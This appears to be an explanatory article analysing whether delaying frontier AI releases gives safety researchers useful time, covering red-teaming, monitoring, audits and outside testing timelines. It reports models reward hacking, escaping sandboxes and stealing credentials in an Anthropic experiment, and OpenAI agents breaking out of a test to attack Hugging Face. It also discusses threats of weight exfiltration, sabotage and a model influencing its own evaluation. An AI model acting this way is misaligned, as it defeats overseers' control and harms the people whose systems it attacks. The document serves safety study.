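# Delaying the release of an AI model: whether a few months help safety research, and how the time has been used

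## What is being delayed, and who gains the time?

Developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually have a new model for weeks or months before they release it to the public. They need that time to finish the model, test it and build a product around it. Occasionally a developer delays a release longer than it had planned and gives safety as the reason. The claim is that safety researchers can use the extra few months to make the model safer.

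Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a broader version of the claim, about the pace of the whole field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention has time to keep up, and that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". Whether a delay makes anyone safer depends on who can work during the delay and whether they would have done the same work anyway.

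### From pretraining to general release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages that often overlap. After collecting and cleaning data, the developer begins pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

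Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model behaves and what it refuses. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others. A lot of alignment work happens during post-training. Alignment is the extent to which a model does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it.

Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, rather than testing only once at the end. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers measure whether the model can give serious help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In red-teaming, experts deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the faults they find. Both methods have limits that extra days alone do not remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that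 results before release do not reliably predict risk in real use, and that models have become better able to tell when they are being tested.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, including to build later models. It can begin during post-training, long before outsiders see the model. Meanwhile, the developer assembles the product, which often includes a misuse classifier, a separate system that detects and blocks harmful requests or answers. Because the classifier is separate, engineers can keep improving it after release without retraining the model.

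Some models then go to selected outside users in a limited release. General release makes the model available to any customer. Around that time the developer may publish a system card, its own report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

### Four different things called a delay

A developer can hold back at several of these points, and news reports often conflate them. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei described delays to the general release of some models, the internal use of another and the pretraining of the next. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied the six weeks to the public release and internal use of an existing model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI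 model over safety concerns* applied them to pretraining. A title such as Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) does not show that one of the delays concerned a model that did not exist yet. This limits the work that can be done during that delay, because nobody can red-team a model before it exists.

**Later general release** is what most people mean by a delay. The developer has a working model, and customers wait for it. The developer's own safety staff benefit most, because they can fix faults, improve the classifiers and retest the model. Outside testers benefit only if the developer lets them keep working during the added weeks.

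A delay helps defenders, such as the people who maintain widely used software, but only a little. Attackers do not have the model yet, but the maintainers do not have it either and may not know what kind of attack to prepare for. Governments are in much the same position unless the developer briefs them or gives their testing bodies access.

Some risks continue even while a model's public release is delayed. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes three. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended when staff run it as an agent inside the company, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside machines. METR considers testing before release probably necessary, but argues that it comes too late for these three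 dangers if the model is already in use inside the company.

METR also objects to secrecy, though it concedes that secrecy offers some protection. Its example of the harm is a model that can produce photorealistic images of any scene. People can learn to distrust images if they know that such a model exists, but otherwise they may be fooled. If a model is kept secret during a delay, the public cannot use that time to prepare for it.

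**Limited release first** gives more of the time to defenders. A software maintainer with early access can run the model on their own code, then find and repair weak points before an attacker has the same tool. This is feasible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but it leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from such help. Early access is one way to favor defenders, provided they have the staff to make the repairs.

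The developer also learns from real use by a group small enough to watch closely. Maintainers outside that group benefit much less, since they may receive a warning or a fix from someone with access but cannot search their own code with the model. Each added user could misuse the model, so choosing who gets access is a safety decision.

**Restricted internal deployment** keeps the model from some of the developer's own staff and systems. It gives safety staff time to test the model and build monitoring while few colleagues depend on it. CyberScoop quotes Amodei describing a case in which Anthropic limited the use of a model while it "continued testing and strengthened our monitoring and controls". Restricting internal use addresses risks that delaying general release does not, above all misuse by employees and unintended actions by the model inside the company.

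A developer can also restrict one use of a model. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, as Lotz describes it, applies to using a new model in research meant to make future models more capable. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that safety work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. A rule like this gives outside testers, software maintainers and governments no extra access, and it need not change the date of general release. If the restriction slows work on the next model, these groups may have more time before that model arrives, but this gain is indirect and hard to measure.

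**A later start to pretraining** gives more time to engineers who secure the computers that will hold the weights, and to researchers who review the training data or improve the methods, because their work has to come before training. Alignment researchers can experiment on older models in the meantime, but outside testers have nothing new to examine. Maintainers and governments may have more time before the next model arrives, if a rival does not release something equally capable first.

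Of the four delays, only a later start to pretraining postpones the point at which there are model weights to steal. METR points out that training is much harder to reverse than use. A developer can withdraw a model from customers, or from its own staff, and end the risks of that use. But once the weights exist, somebody can steal them, whether or not anyone is using the model.

### The interval is longer than the delay

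Every model has an interval between the end of its main training and its general release. Post-training, testing and product work fill most of this interval, and would even if nobody were especially worried about safety. A delay is time that a developer adds beyond its planned release date. The two are easy to confuse because a developer could truthfully say "we spent months on safety before release" about either.

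An invented model shows the difference.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Pretraining ends and post-training begins |
| 16 March | The developer's staff start to use the model |
| 20 April | Outside testers get access for four weeks |
| 18 May | Outside testing ends; limited release to selected companies begins |
| 3 June | Red-teamers find that the misuse classifier misses a family of cyberattack requests |
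| 10 June | Planned date of general release |
| 1 July | Actual date of general release |

The interval is five months, from 1 February to 1 July, but only the last three weeks, from 10 June, are the delay. Judging the delay requires comparing the model customers received on 1 July with the one they would have received on 10 June. The February post-training and the April outside tests apply to both, so they cannot count as benefits of the delay.

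If engineers repaired the classifier and the red-teamers failed to get past it when they tried again, the three-week delay had a definite benefit. But the repair might have taken only five days, with the rest of the time going to a marketing schedule. Since a developer can update a classifier after release, the delay should be compared with a release on 10 June and a repair on 15 June. By that comparison, the delay avoided five days in which the released model had a known fault. That could matter a lot if the fault was serious, but it is a much smaller benefit than five months of safety work. The outside testers, whose access ended on 18 May, gained no time.

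If the same developer had started pretraining three weeks later and kept the rest of its plan, every date in the table would have been three weeks later, and the interval would still have been five months. Nobody would have had extra time with the finished model, though the security team would have had three more weeks before there were any weights to protect.

The length of a delay is also a poor measure of care. A developer that plans one month of testing and overruns by three weeks has a delay, even though it tests for less time than a developer that plans eight months and keeps to its plan. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart without the original plan, which developers rarely publish. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its postponed pretraining.

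### Open-weight models cannot come back

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers and lets customers send requests to them can repair a safeguard for everybody at once, or shut the model off. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, and such a model is called open-weight. Hosting sites can remove their copies, but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further, and nobody can make them install an update.

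This changes the value of time before release. In the invented example, the developer could have released the model first and repaired the classifier five days later. That doesn't work with open weights, because users who run the model on their own machines don't have to run the classifier. Any protection has to be in the weights before they are published, and it has to withstand attempts to remove it.

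Some protection against hostile retraining has to be built in before a model is trained. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent such retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. If so, a few weeks spent before pretraining could do more for the safety of an open-weight model than the same weeks just before release. A delay before release still gives developers time to discover a dangerous ability and cancel publication, which is impossible once the weights are public.

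### "Staged release" used to mean something else

Developers call a cautious release a "staged release", but the term has changed its meaning since 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) used it for OpenAI's publication of GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. Each new stage gave the public a different, larger model. The delays were meant to let OpenAI learn from the smaller versions before it published the larger ones, while researchers worked on countermeasures and the public got used to convincing machine-written text.

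The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term to mean releasing a model to progressively larger groups of people. The model can be the same at every stage. The term has no exact definition for models that run on the developer's computers, and a developer may also begin with fewer functions, for example by not letting customers train the model further.

The two versions give the time to different people. In 2019 anyone could study a small GPT-2, but had to guess how far the findings would apply to the larger one. Under the newer practice, a chosen group can study the same model that everyone else will get later. A developer can also end a limited release if the group finds something bad, whereas OpenAI could not take back any size of GPT-2 after publishing it.

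## What could safety researchers do with a few more months?

In his September 2026 essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei raised the main objection himself: "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Models then could not act coherently on their own and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers had little dangerous behaviour to study. Amodei compares doing safety research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

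He argues that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong otherwise. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, by the Dutch blogger Vonk (2026), describes an experiment that illustrates this. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a large model in 80 training environments with known loopholes. A training environment is a practice task with an automatic score, and a loophole lets the model earn the score without doing the task. By the end, 40% of the model's attempts involved some form of cheating. In simulated tests, the model also broke out of its sandbox, the closed-off computer system meant to contain it, and stole credentials to get an answer key. A model from 2023 would have been too weak to attempt most of this.

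Amodei's argument about 2023 is strongest for research into how models behave. Even without a more capable model, engineers could have used a pause that year to secure their computers, and testers could have written better tests. If researchers could learn as little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023 as the comparison with bacteria suggests, they may also learn little from the models of 2026 about much more capable successors, and some of what they learn during a delay will soon be out of date.

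### From two years to six weeks

Amodei gives four uses for the time: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation (The Indian Express; Mint). *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) explains what he includes in each. Operational excellence means avoiding careless mistakes in development by monitoring the models, keeping them inside their sandboxes, removing loopholes from training environments and correcting problems in the data. Alignment work trains models to behave well, and interpretability studies what happens inside them. Evaluation needs a wider range of tests because more capable models get better at appearing aligned while hiding real problems.

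But Amodei was writing about "an extra year or two" for the whole field. Six weeks is about 6% to 12% of that. The case for a long slowdown therefore doesn't automatically apply to a short delay by one company.

Operational work is best suited to a delay of a few months, because much of it consists of known repairs that nobody has got round to. It also matters for security. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that imperfect filtering of broken training environments contributed to security incidents at Anthropic. Engineers know how to look for broken environments, and six more weeks would let them check more environments.

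How much extra time helps depends on where the danger comes from. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Amodei's view that operational excellence and a moderate amount of caution can make the risks of AI acceptably small. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but finds no explanation of why Amodei expects that developers can build much more powerful ones safely. A few weeks of careful work could remove a good part of the danger if it comes mainly from sloppiness, but six weeks of fixing mistakes won't be enough if nobody yet knows how to align a very capable model.

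Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. She thinks a fixed number of weeks is the wrong goal. On this view, a developer decides which standards the model must meet and waits until it meets them, so nobody can know the length of the delay in advance.

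Anthropic's postponement of pretraining depends partly on a safety condition. It is planned to end in January, but Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes Amodei's promise to extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress". This is a looser condition than passing a test written beforehand. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and robustness of such efforts will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally. Researchers often can't tell whether a model has met a safety condition for alignment, and the condition is only useful if they can.

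### Looking for faults

**Dangerous-capability evaluations** begin with a threat, such as someone breaking into a company's network. Testers write tasks that a model could complete only if it could seriously help someone carry out the threat. They run the model on each task many times, with suitable tools, and vary the instructions to get its best performance. Experts then compare the results with what people can do without the model, and the developer decides whether the model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

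Testers can write the tasks long before the model exists, but they need a model close to its final form to run them on. If engineers change the weights afterwards, testers have to repeat at least some of the runs. How long the testing takes depends on computing power and the length of the tasks. With more chips, testers can run many tasks at once, and AI systems can mark many of the answers, so an extra week is enough for quite a lot of automated testing if the tests are ready.

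Studies of what people can do with a model's help are much slower. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. Everyone attempted a series of tasks that together resembled producing a virus. About 5% of the people with AI help completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

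The laboratory work lasted from June to August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. A trial like this could not fit into a six-week delay, even if the researchers had recruited everyone beforehand. More staff would let more novices work at once but would not make cells grow faster. AI help with the statistics would shorten only the last part. By the time the results were public, developers had newer models, so the trial could not establish how much help those models would give.

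The result also shows why researchers can't just make such a trial smaller. The percentages represent four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, researchers could confidently detect an effect only if the difference between the groups were large or the trial had many more participants. A developer that wants this kind of evidence has to plan the study well ahead, probably using an older model, and then judge how far the results apply to the new one.

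Red-teaming is easier to fit into a few months. Experts usually attack the model with its safeguards switched on and record which attacks work. Staff then try to reproduce each attack, since some succeed only by luck, and give engineers a list of faults to fix, ranked by how much damage they could do.

Experts who look for faults by attacking a model need a working version, but they can start with an early one and continue with a later one. How long they need depends on their skill and on how quickly they stop finding new faults. Developers often give outside testers much less time than the delay lasts. Adding experts helps because they try different attacks, but only up to a point, since one person may need several weeks to develop a difficult attack. AI systems can generate and try large numbers of attacks, which leaves the experts free to work on unusual ones.

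*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month red-teaming exercise at Anthropic in which 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a model protected by misuse classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would have got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Thirteen people working full-time could put in 3,000 hours in six weeks, which would fit into a delay of a few months, but they would bring fewer ideas than 183 people and might not find the same faults.

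### Repairing the model

**Corrective post-training** changes a model's weights to remove a fault. Engineers have to reproduce the fault and work out why it occurs. They then write new training examples, or repair the environments that rewarded the bad behaviour, and train the model again. Finally, they check whether the fault is gone, whether rewording the request brings it back, and whether the new training has damaged anything else.

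This work requires the model itself. A narrow fault, such as a failure to refuse one kind of request, may take days to repair. A general habit like cheating takes longer, because it can come from many places in training. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's experiment, the model cheated more than 5% of the time in about 62 of the 80 environments (78%). To remove the cause, a team would have had to repair dozens of environments, and in normal training it would first have to find out which ones were broken.

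More engineers can inspect more environments, and AI agents may be able to do much of the work. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents work on mitigating ten alignment failures. Unlike the novices in the laboratory trial, agents can try several repairs at once and keep going overnight. But someone still has to test the repaired model on problems that the agent did not see. An agent that sees only a test score might raise the score without fixing the underlying fault, which is the same kind of cheating that engineers are trying to get rid of.

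**Misuse classifiers** depend less on the finished model, because engineers can do most of the work while it is still in training. They decide which content to block, collect examples of harmful and harmless requests (many of them written by another AI model), and train the classifier on these. They also set how readily it blocks content. A stricter setting blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Engineers need the finished model only to check its actual answers and adjust the classifier's settings.

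Balancing safety and usefulness can take longer than training. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the version that survived two months of attacks refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. They then built a more practical version, which increased refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by about 24%. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge in about a week. The two-month test had used a different version, so it could not guarantee the safety of the later one.

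Engineers can keep improving a classifier after release, so an extra month before release helps classifiers less than it helps work that has to stop once customers have the model.

### Watching the model and guarding its weights

**Monitoring** means recording what a model does and reviewing the records for signs of danger. Engineers choose which actions to record, build an automatic reviewer to flag suspicious ones, and decide who can stop the model. They also stage harmless incidents to test whether the reviewer flags them. They can build the system around an older model, but they need to see how the new one behaves in normal work before they can decide how sensitive the reviewer should be. Otherwise staff get so many false warnings that they stop reading them.

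Collecting ordinary records takes time, whatever the size of the team, and people alone could not review them all. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in a security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Vonk, investigators counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person reading one item a minute would need about 29 full working weeks to read them all. An AI reviewer is far faster, but engineers then have to test whether the agents can fool it.

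According to Vonk, OpenAI had never meant to release the research model that led the attack, so delaying public release would not have prevented it. Extra weeks for monitoring help most when the developer also restricts internal use.

Security engineers can work on **protecting the weights** before the model is finished. They list the people and machines that can reach where the weights will be stored, remove unnecessary access, and restrict what can leave the network. They also fix weak points in the software, then hire attackers to look for more. A delay helps them most before pretraining, when there are no weights to steal.

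Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company is also replacing software from other suppliers with its own, partly written by its model Claude. AI makes finding weak points much faster, but engineers still have to repair them without breaking the systems that staff depend on. Moving years of research work to new computers may take longer than finding the faults in the old ones. The number of repairs is hard to interpret, because one serious fault could matter more than 18,000 trivial ones.

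Different staff can do all of this work during testing and post-training. If a developer delays a model to fix its behaviour, its security engineers can use the same weeks. The extra time helps little, however, if the model's weights have already been on poorly protected computers for months.

### Finding out what the model wants and how it works

An **alignment audit** is an investigation into whether a model has goals or habits that nobody intended. Auditors talk to the model, put it in situations where it could misbehave, search its training data and examine its internal workings. They test their suspicions with experiments that would come out differently if they were wrong. They need a nearly final model because further training can change the habits they are investigating.

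In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden goal and gave four teams three days to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not. The result is encouraging for short delays, but the researchers had planted the goal, so there was certainly something to find. In a real audit, a team that finds nothing after three days has to decide whether the model is safe or whether they have missed something. Extra weeks would let them try more ideas, but finding nothing would still not prove that the model has no hidden goal.

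An investigation after an incident has a clearer question than an open-ended search for problems. METR spent six days at OpenAI in August 2026, according to Vonk, and its investigators already knew that an attack had taken place. Six days may be enough to work out much of what happened, but far too few to rule out other problems that no one has noticed.

**Interpretability** could eventually give auditors evidence beyond the model's behaviour. Ball reports that Amodei compares it to a scan of an AI's brain. But the methods don't always give a clear answer, and Amodei concedes that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models. Vonk notes his estimate that a focused effort could improve this a great deal in one to two years. Six weeks is enough to use existing methods on a new model, once researchers have fitted their tools to its weights. Inventing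 a much better method in that time would take luck.

**Basic research** depends even less on the release date. Researchers looking for new ways to train honest models, supervise models more capable than their supervisors, or detect deception can often work with older models. Progress depends on ideas, failed experiments and attempts by others to repeat results, none of which finish on a planned date. New staff need time to learn the field, so a company that moves engineers into alignment research for six weeks may spend much of the first month training them. AI systems can run more experiments, but someone still has to choose them and decide whether to believe the results.

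Basic research would benefit more than other safety work from Amodei's year or two, and less from six weeks. A single delayed release gives basic researchers little they didn't already have. They benefit mainly if more capable models arrive later across the field, so that a new method is ready before anybody needs it. Whether one developer can cause that delay alone depends on its competitors.

### What counts as a gain

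The invented example of a three-week delay compared two release dates, and the same comparison works for any delay. The gain is the work finished by the later release date, minus the work that the developer would have finished by that same date without the delay:

**G = W(delay) − W(no delay)**

Suppose a developer knows of ten faults in a model on the planned release date, delays the release by six weeks, and repairs all ten in that time. If the company had released the model on time, the same engineers would have spent some of those six weeks on customers' problems and repaired only seven. The delay therefore allows three more repairs. It also prevents customers from being exposed to the other seven faults before engineers repair them.

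The formula can't give a precise number, because nobody can add a repaired classifier to a new finding about deception, and researchers can only guess what work would have happened without the delay. It is still useful for identifying delays that are likely to achieve very little. If a delay leaves the same people doing the same work at the same speed, on a model the developer could have repaired after release, it adds almost no finished work.

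A developer can get more from a delay by moving people or computing power from other work to safety, as Anthropic did with staff in autumn 2026. It can also use the weeks for work that would be useless if done after release, such as building protections into open weights. But if safety researchers spend six more weeks on this model, they may start six weeks late on the next one, in which case the delay doesn't increase the total amount of safety work.

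For a delay to pretraining, the date that matters is the start of training. Anthropic had originally planned to begin pretraining in November, and it had already finished 18,000 security repairs when it announced the delay on 30 November. Some of those repairs may have been made in the first days of the added time, while others may be much older. The older ones have to be subtracted, so the total does not show how many repairs the delay made possible.

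### A 42-day calendar

Some safety work must be done in sequence. Engineers can't repair a fault until someone finds it, and testers can't test the repaired model until engineers have trained it. The hypothetical calendar below assumes that a developer holds back a finished model for 42 days and that each step takes a plausible number of days.

| Days | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | **Test:** evaluators and red-teamers look for faults and rank them |
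| 8–12 | **Fix:** engineers find the causes and prepare new training material |
| 13–16 | **Retrain:** engineers train the model again |
| 17–21 | **Retest:** testers check the repairs and look for new damage |
| 22–26 | **Fix:** engineers work on whatever the retest found |
| 27–30 | **Retrain:** engineers train the model a second time |
| 31–35 | **Retest:** testers check the model again |
| 36–42 | **Release work:** staff make the final decision, complete the system card and prepare the product |

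Six weeks is enough time for only two rounds of repair. The opening test and the release work take a week each, which leaves 28 days, and each round of fixing, retraining and retesting takes 14. If the test on day 35 finds another serious fault, a third round would postpone the release from day 42 to day 56. A developer that followed Toner's advice would wait, but one with a fixed date would have to release the model with the fault or restrict what customers can do with it.

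Starting with a known fault doesn't change the number of rounds. If testers have already finished the first week's work when the delay begins, the developer has 35 days for repairs. That is enough for two rounds, with a week to spare. Engineers could use that week to look harder for causes or do a longer final test.

Speeding up one step may not add a round either. Suppose AI agents reduce the time for each fix from five days to two. A round then takes 11 days, and three rounds need 33 days, five more than are available. If engineers also cut retraining from four days to two, a round takes nine days and the developer can just fit in a third. If fixes and retraining take their original times but outside experts need ten days for each retest instead of five, a round takes 19 days and the developer can complete only one.

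Short delays are especially inefficient because the first test and the release work take a week each, however long the delay is. Under the original assumptions, a three-week delay has room for both but not for a complete repair. Doubling the delay from 42 to 84 days increases the number of rounds from two to five. Later rounds may find less than earlier ones, so five rounds may not be two and a half times as useful as two.

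The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research on more capable ones. Sambad English reports that Amodei wants an initial period of 60 to 90 days for such work. On the illustrative calendar, 14 days is enough to test the model and prepare a repair, but retraining would not finish until day 16. Researchers could learn during the wait that they should not use the model yet. A 60-day wait would allow three rounds of repair, and a 90-day wait would allow five, even with the last week reserved for a final decision.

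Meanwhile, other teams can work through all 42 days, as long as they do not need the same computers or experts. Security engineers can keep repairing the company's systems, and classifier engineers can collect more examples. But if a fault comes from the pretraining data, 42 days may only be enough to hide it. Removing it could mean retraining the model from scratch, which takes weeks or months, before testers have a new version.

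## How long do testers get, and does more time find more?

In the 42-day calendar, testers have a week to look for faults before engineers start fixing them. Outside testers of recent models have often had only about a week for all their work. Many also tested an earlier version than the one customers later used.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by Michael Chen (miclchen), compiles public information on how long outside evaluators had access to each model before release. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that is itself on the list, did the research, which was then spot-checked and corrected. Chen asks readers who need verified figures to consult the original documents.

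The list includes only models for which somebody published at least an approximate testing time. Developers disclosed that outsiders had tested many other models but didn't say for how long, so the list may not be typical of the industry. Google appears once, with a model from 2024 that outside groups tested for "a number of weeks". The list also leaves out testing by the developers' own staff, who can start much earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

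The same system card confirms Chen's entries for two outside testers of Opus 4.6: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for safety risks. Elsewhere, the list seems to misattribute a sentence on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Stein et al."; the sentence appears in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

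| Model and release | Outside tester | Testing time | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Not stated | Chen, quoting METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Not stated | Chen, quoting METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | Chen, quoting OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not stated | Chen, quoting both |
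| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Pre-release checkpoint | Chen, quoting METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days at most | Early snapshot | Chen, quoting Anthropic; Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Pre-release checkpoint | Chen, quoting METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Not stated | Chen, quoting Anthropic |
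| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Early snapshot | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | Chen, quoting OpenAI |

The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days, since three weeks contain 15 of them. Other differences are harder to resolve. For example, Charnock and colleagues say in one place that access to Sonnet 4.5 lasted "less than a week" and in another that it lasted one week.

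The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. None of the tests in the table clearly lasted that long. The GPT-5 test came closest. METR received the model exactly four weeks before release but did its evaluation in three weeks, and Chen could not tell whether METR kept access until release.

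Testers can have even less working time than these figures suggest. Apollo received its first snapshot of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release, but indicated it had less time than that for testing. For Opus 4.5, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another government body, had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of red-teaming.

### From six months to "just days"

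OpenAI's testers seem to have had much more time in the past. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that testers had six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

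The newspaper's sources also complained about what OpenAI tested. The company had promised to test for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by training a model further on custom data and bringing in outside experts. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also thought it bad practice to test one version of a model and release another.

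OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said there was no standard requirement for further training, and that it followed best practice.

The contrast between six months and a few days is probably overstated. OpenAI began to recruit outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before release, but its system card does not state how long each of them had the model. A six-month programme can include many people who test for only a week. And if METR had three weeks with o3, not every tester of that model had "just days". Still, eight people gave the newspaper much the same account, and OpenAI defended the shorter tests but did not deny that they were shorter.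 Automation is a reasonable defence of shorter testing when the tests already exist, but it helps less when testers have to invent new ones.

Testing times have not clearly recovered since. METR had three weeks for GPT-5 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days for GPT-5.5. These are different tests by different groups, so they don't establish a trend at OpenAI. UK AISI spent eight days on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and three working days on its successor ten weeks later, though the second test may have been narrower. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that access more than a few weeks before launch was still rare.

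Some testing inside the companies also seems rushed. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* carries a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees who warned that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. A spokesperson said that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously and recognises that it has to improve its security practices faster.

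Anthropic says its staff were short of time, so they used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. A misaligned model could have used this to influence its own assessment. Anthropic does not believe this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warns that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

The longest recent arrangement dates from November 2026, when OpenAI agreed to let a team of six from Apollo work inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will study training and internal use rather than test a particular model before its release.

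### What testers miss when they are short of time

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses. Testers can run existing tests and try basic attacks in that time, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat those that failed. They also can't build the software that a model may need to show its full abilities. With 20 working days, testers can do these things and run each test enough times to get reliable statistics.

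The argument assumes that the number of testers stays the same, so more days mean more hours of expert work. It is based on reasoning about how testers work rather than on measurements. A developer could get some of the same benefit by admitting twice as many testers for half as long, although designing a new test often involves steps that must be done one after another.

Evaluators' own statements partly support the argument. METR cautioned that it had done its work on o3 in "only three weeks", and that most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a single week. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it decided that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time. Its preliminary tests had found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Anthropic published this outcome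 and released the model ten days after Apollo had received its second snapshot. Apollo did not say how long it would have needed, so it's unclear whether a six-week delay would have been enough.

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a similar problem with far more material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days at OpenAI, and got six in total only because the company invited them back twice. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More days would have let people check more of that output. But Greenblatt also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what many agents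 are doing together, which is a problem for basic research to solve.

### Problems that surfaced late

If longer tests find more, some serious faults should have come to light only after weeks or months. According to one report, a GPT-4 tester discovered dangerous capabilities two months into testing. If this happened, every test in the table would have ended too early to catch something similar. But the evidence is weak, because neither The Decoder nor City AM mentions the discovery in its account of OpenAI's testing. And without knowing which capabilities the tester found, we can't tell whether finding them took two months of work or somebody just tried the right test late.

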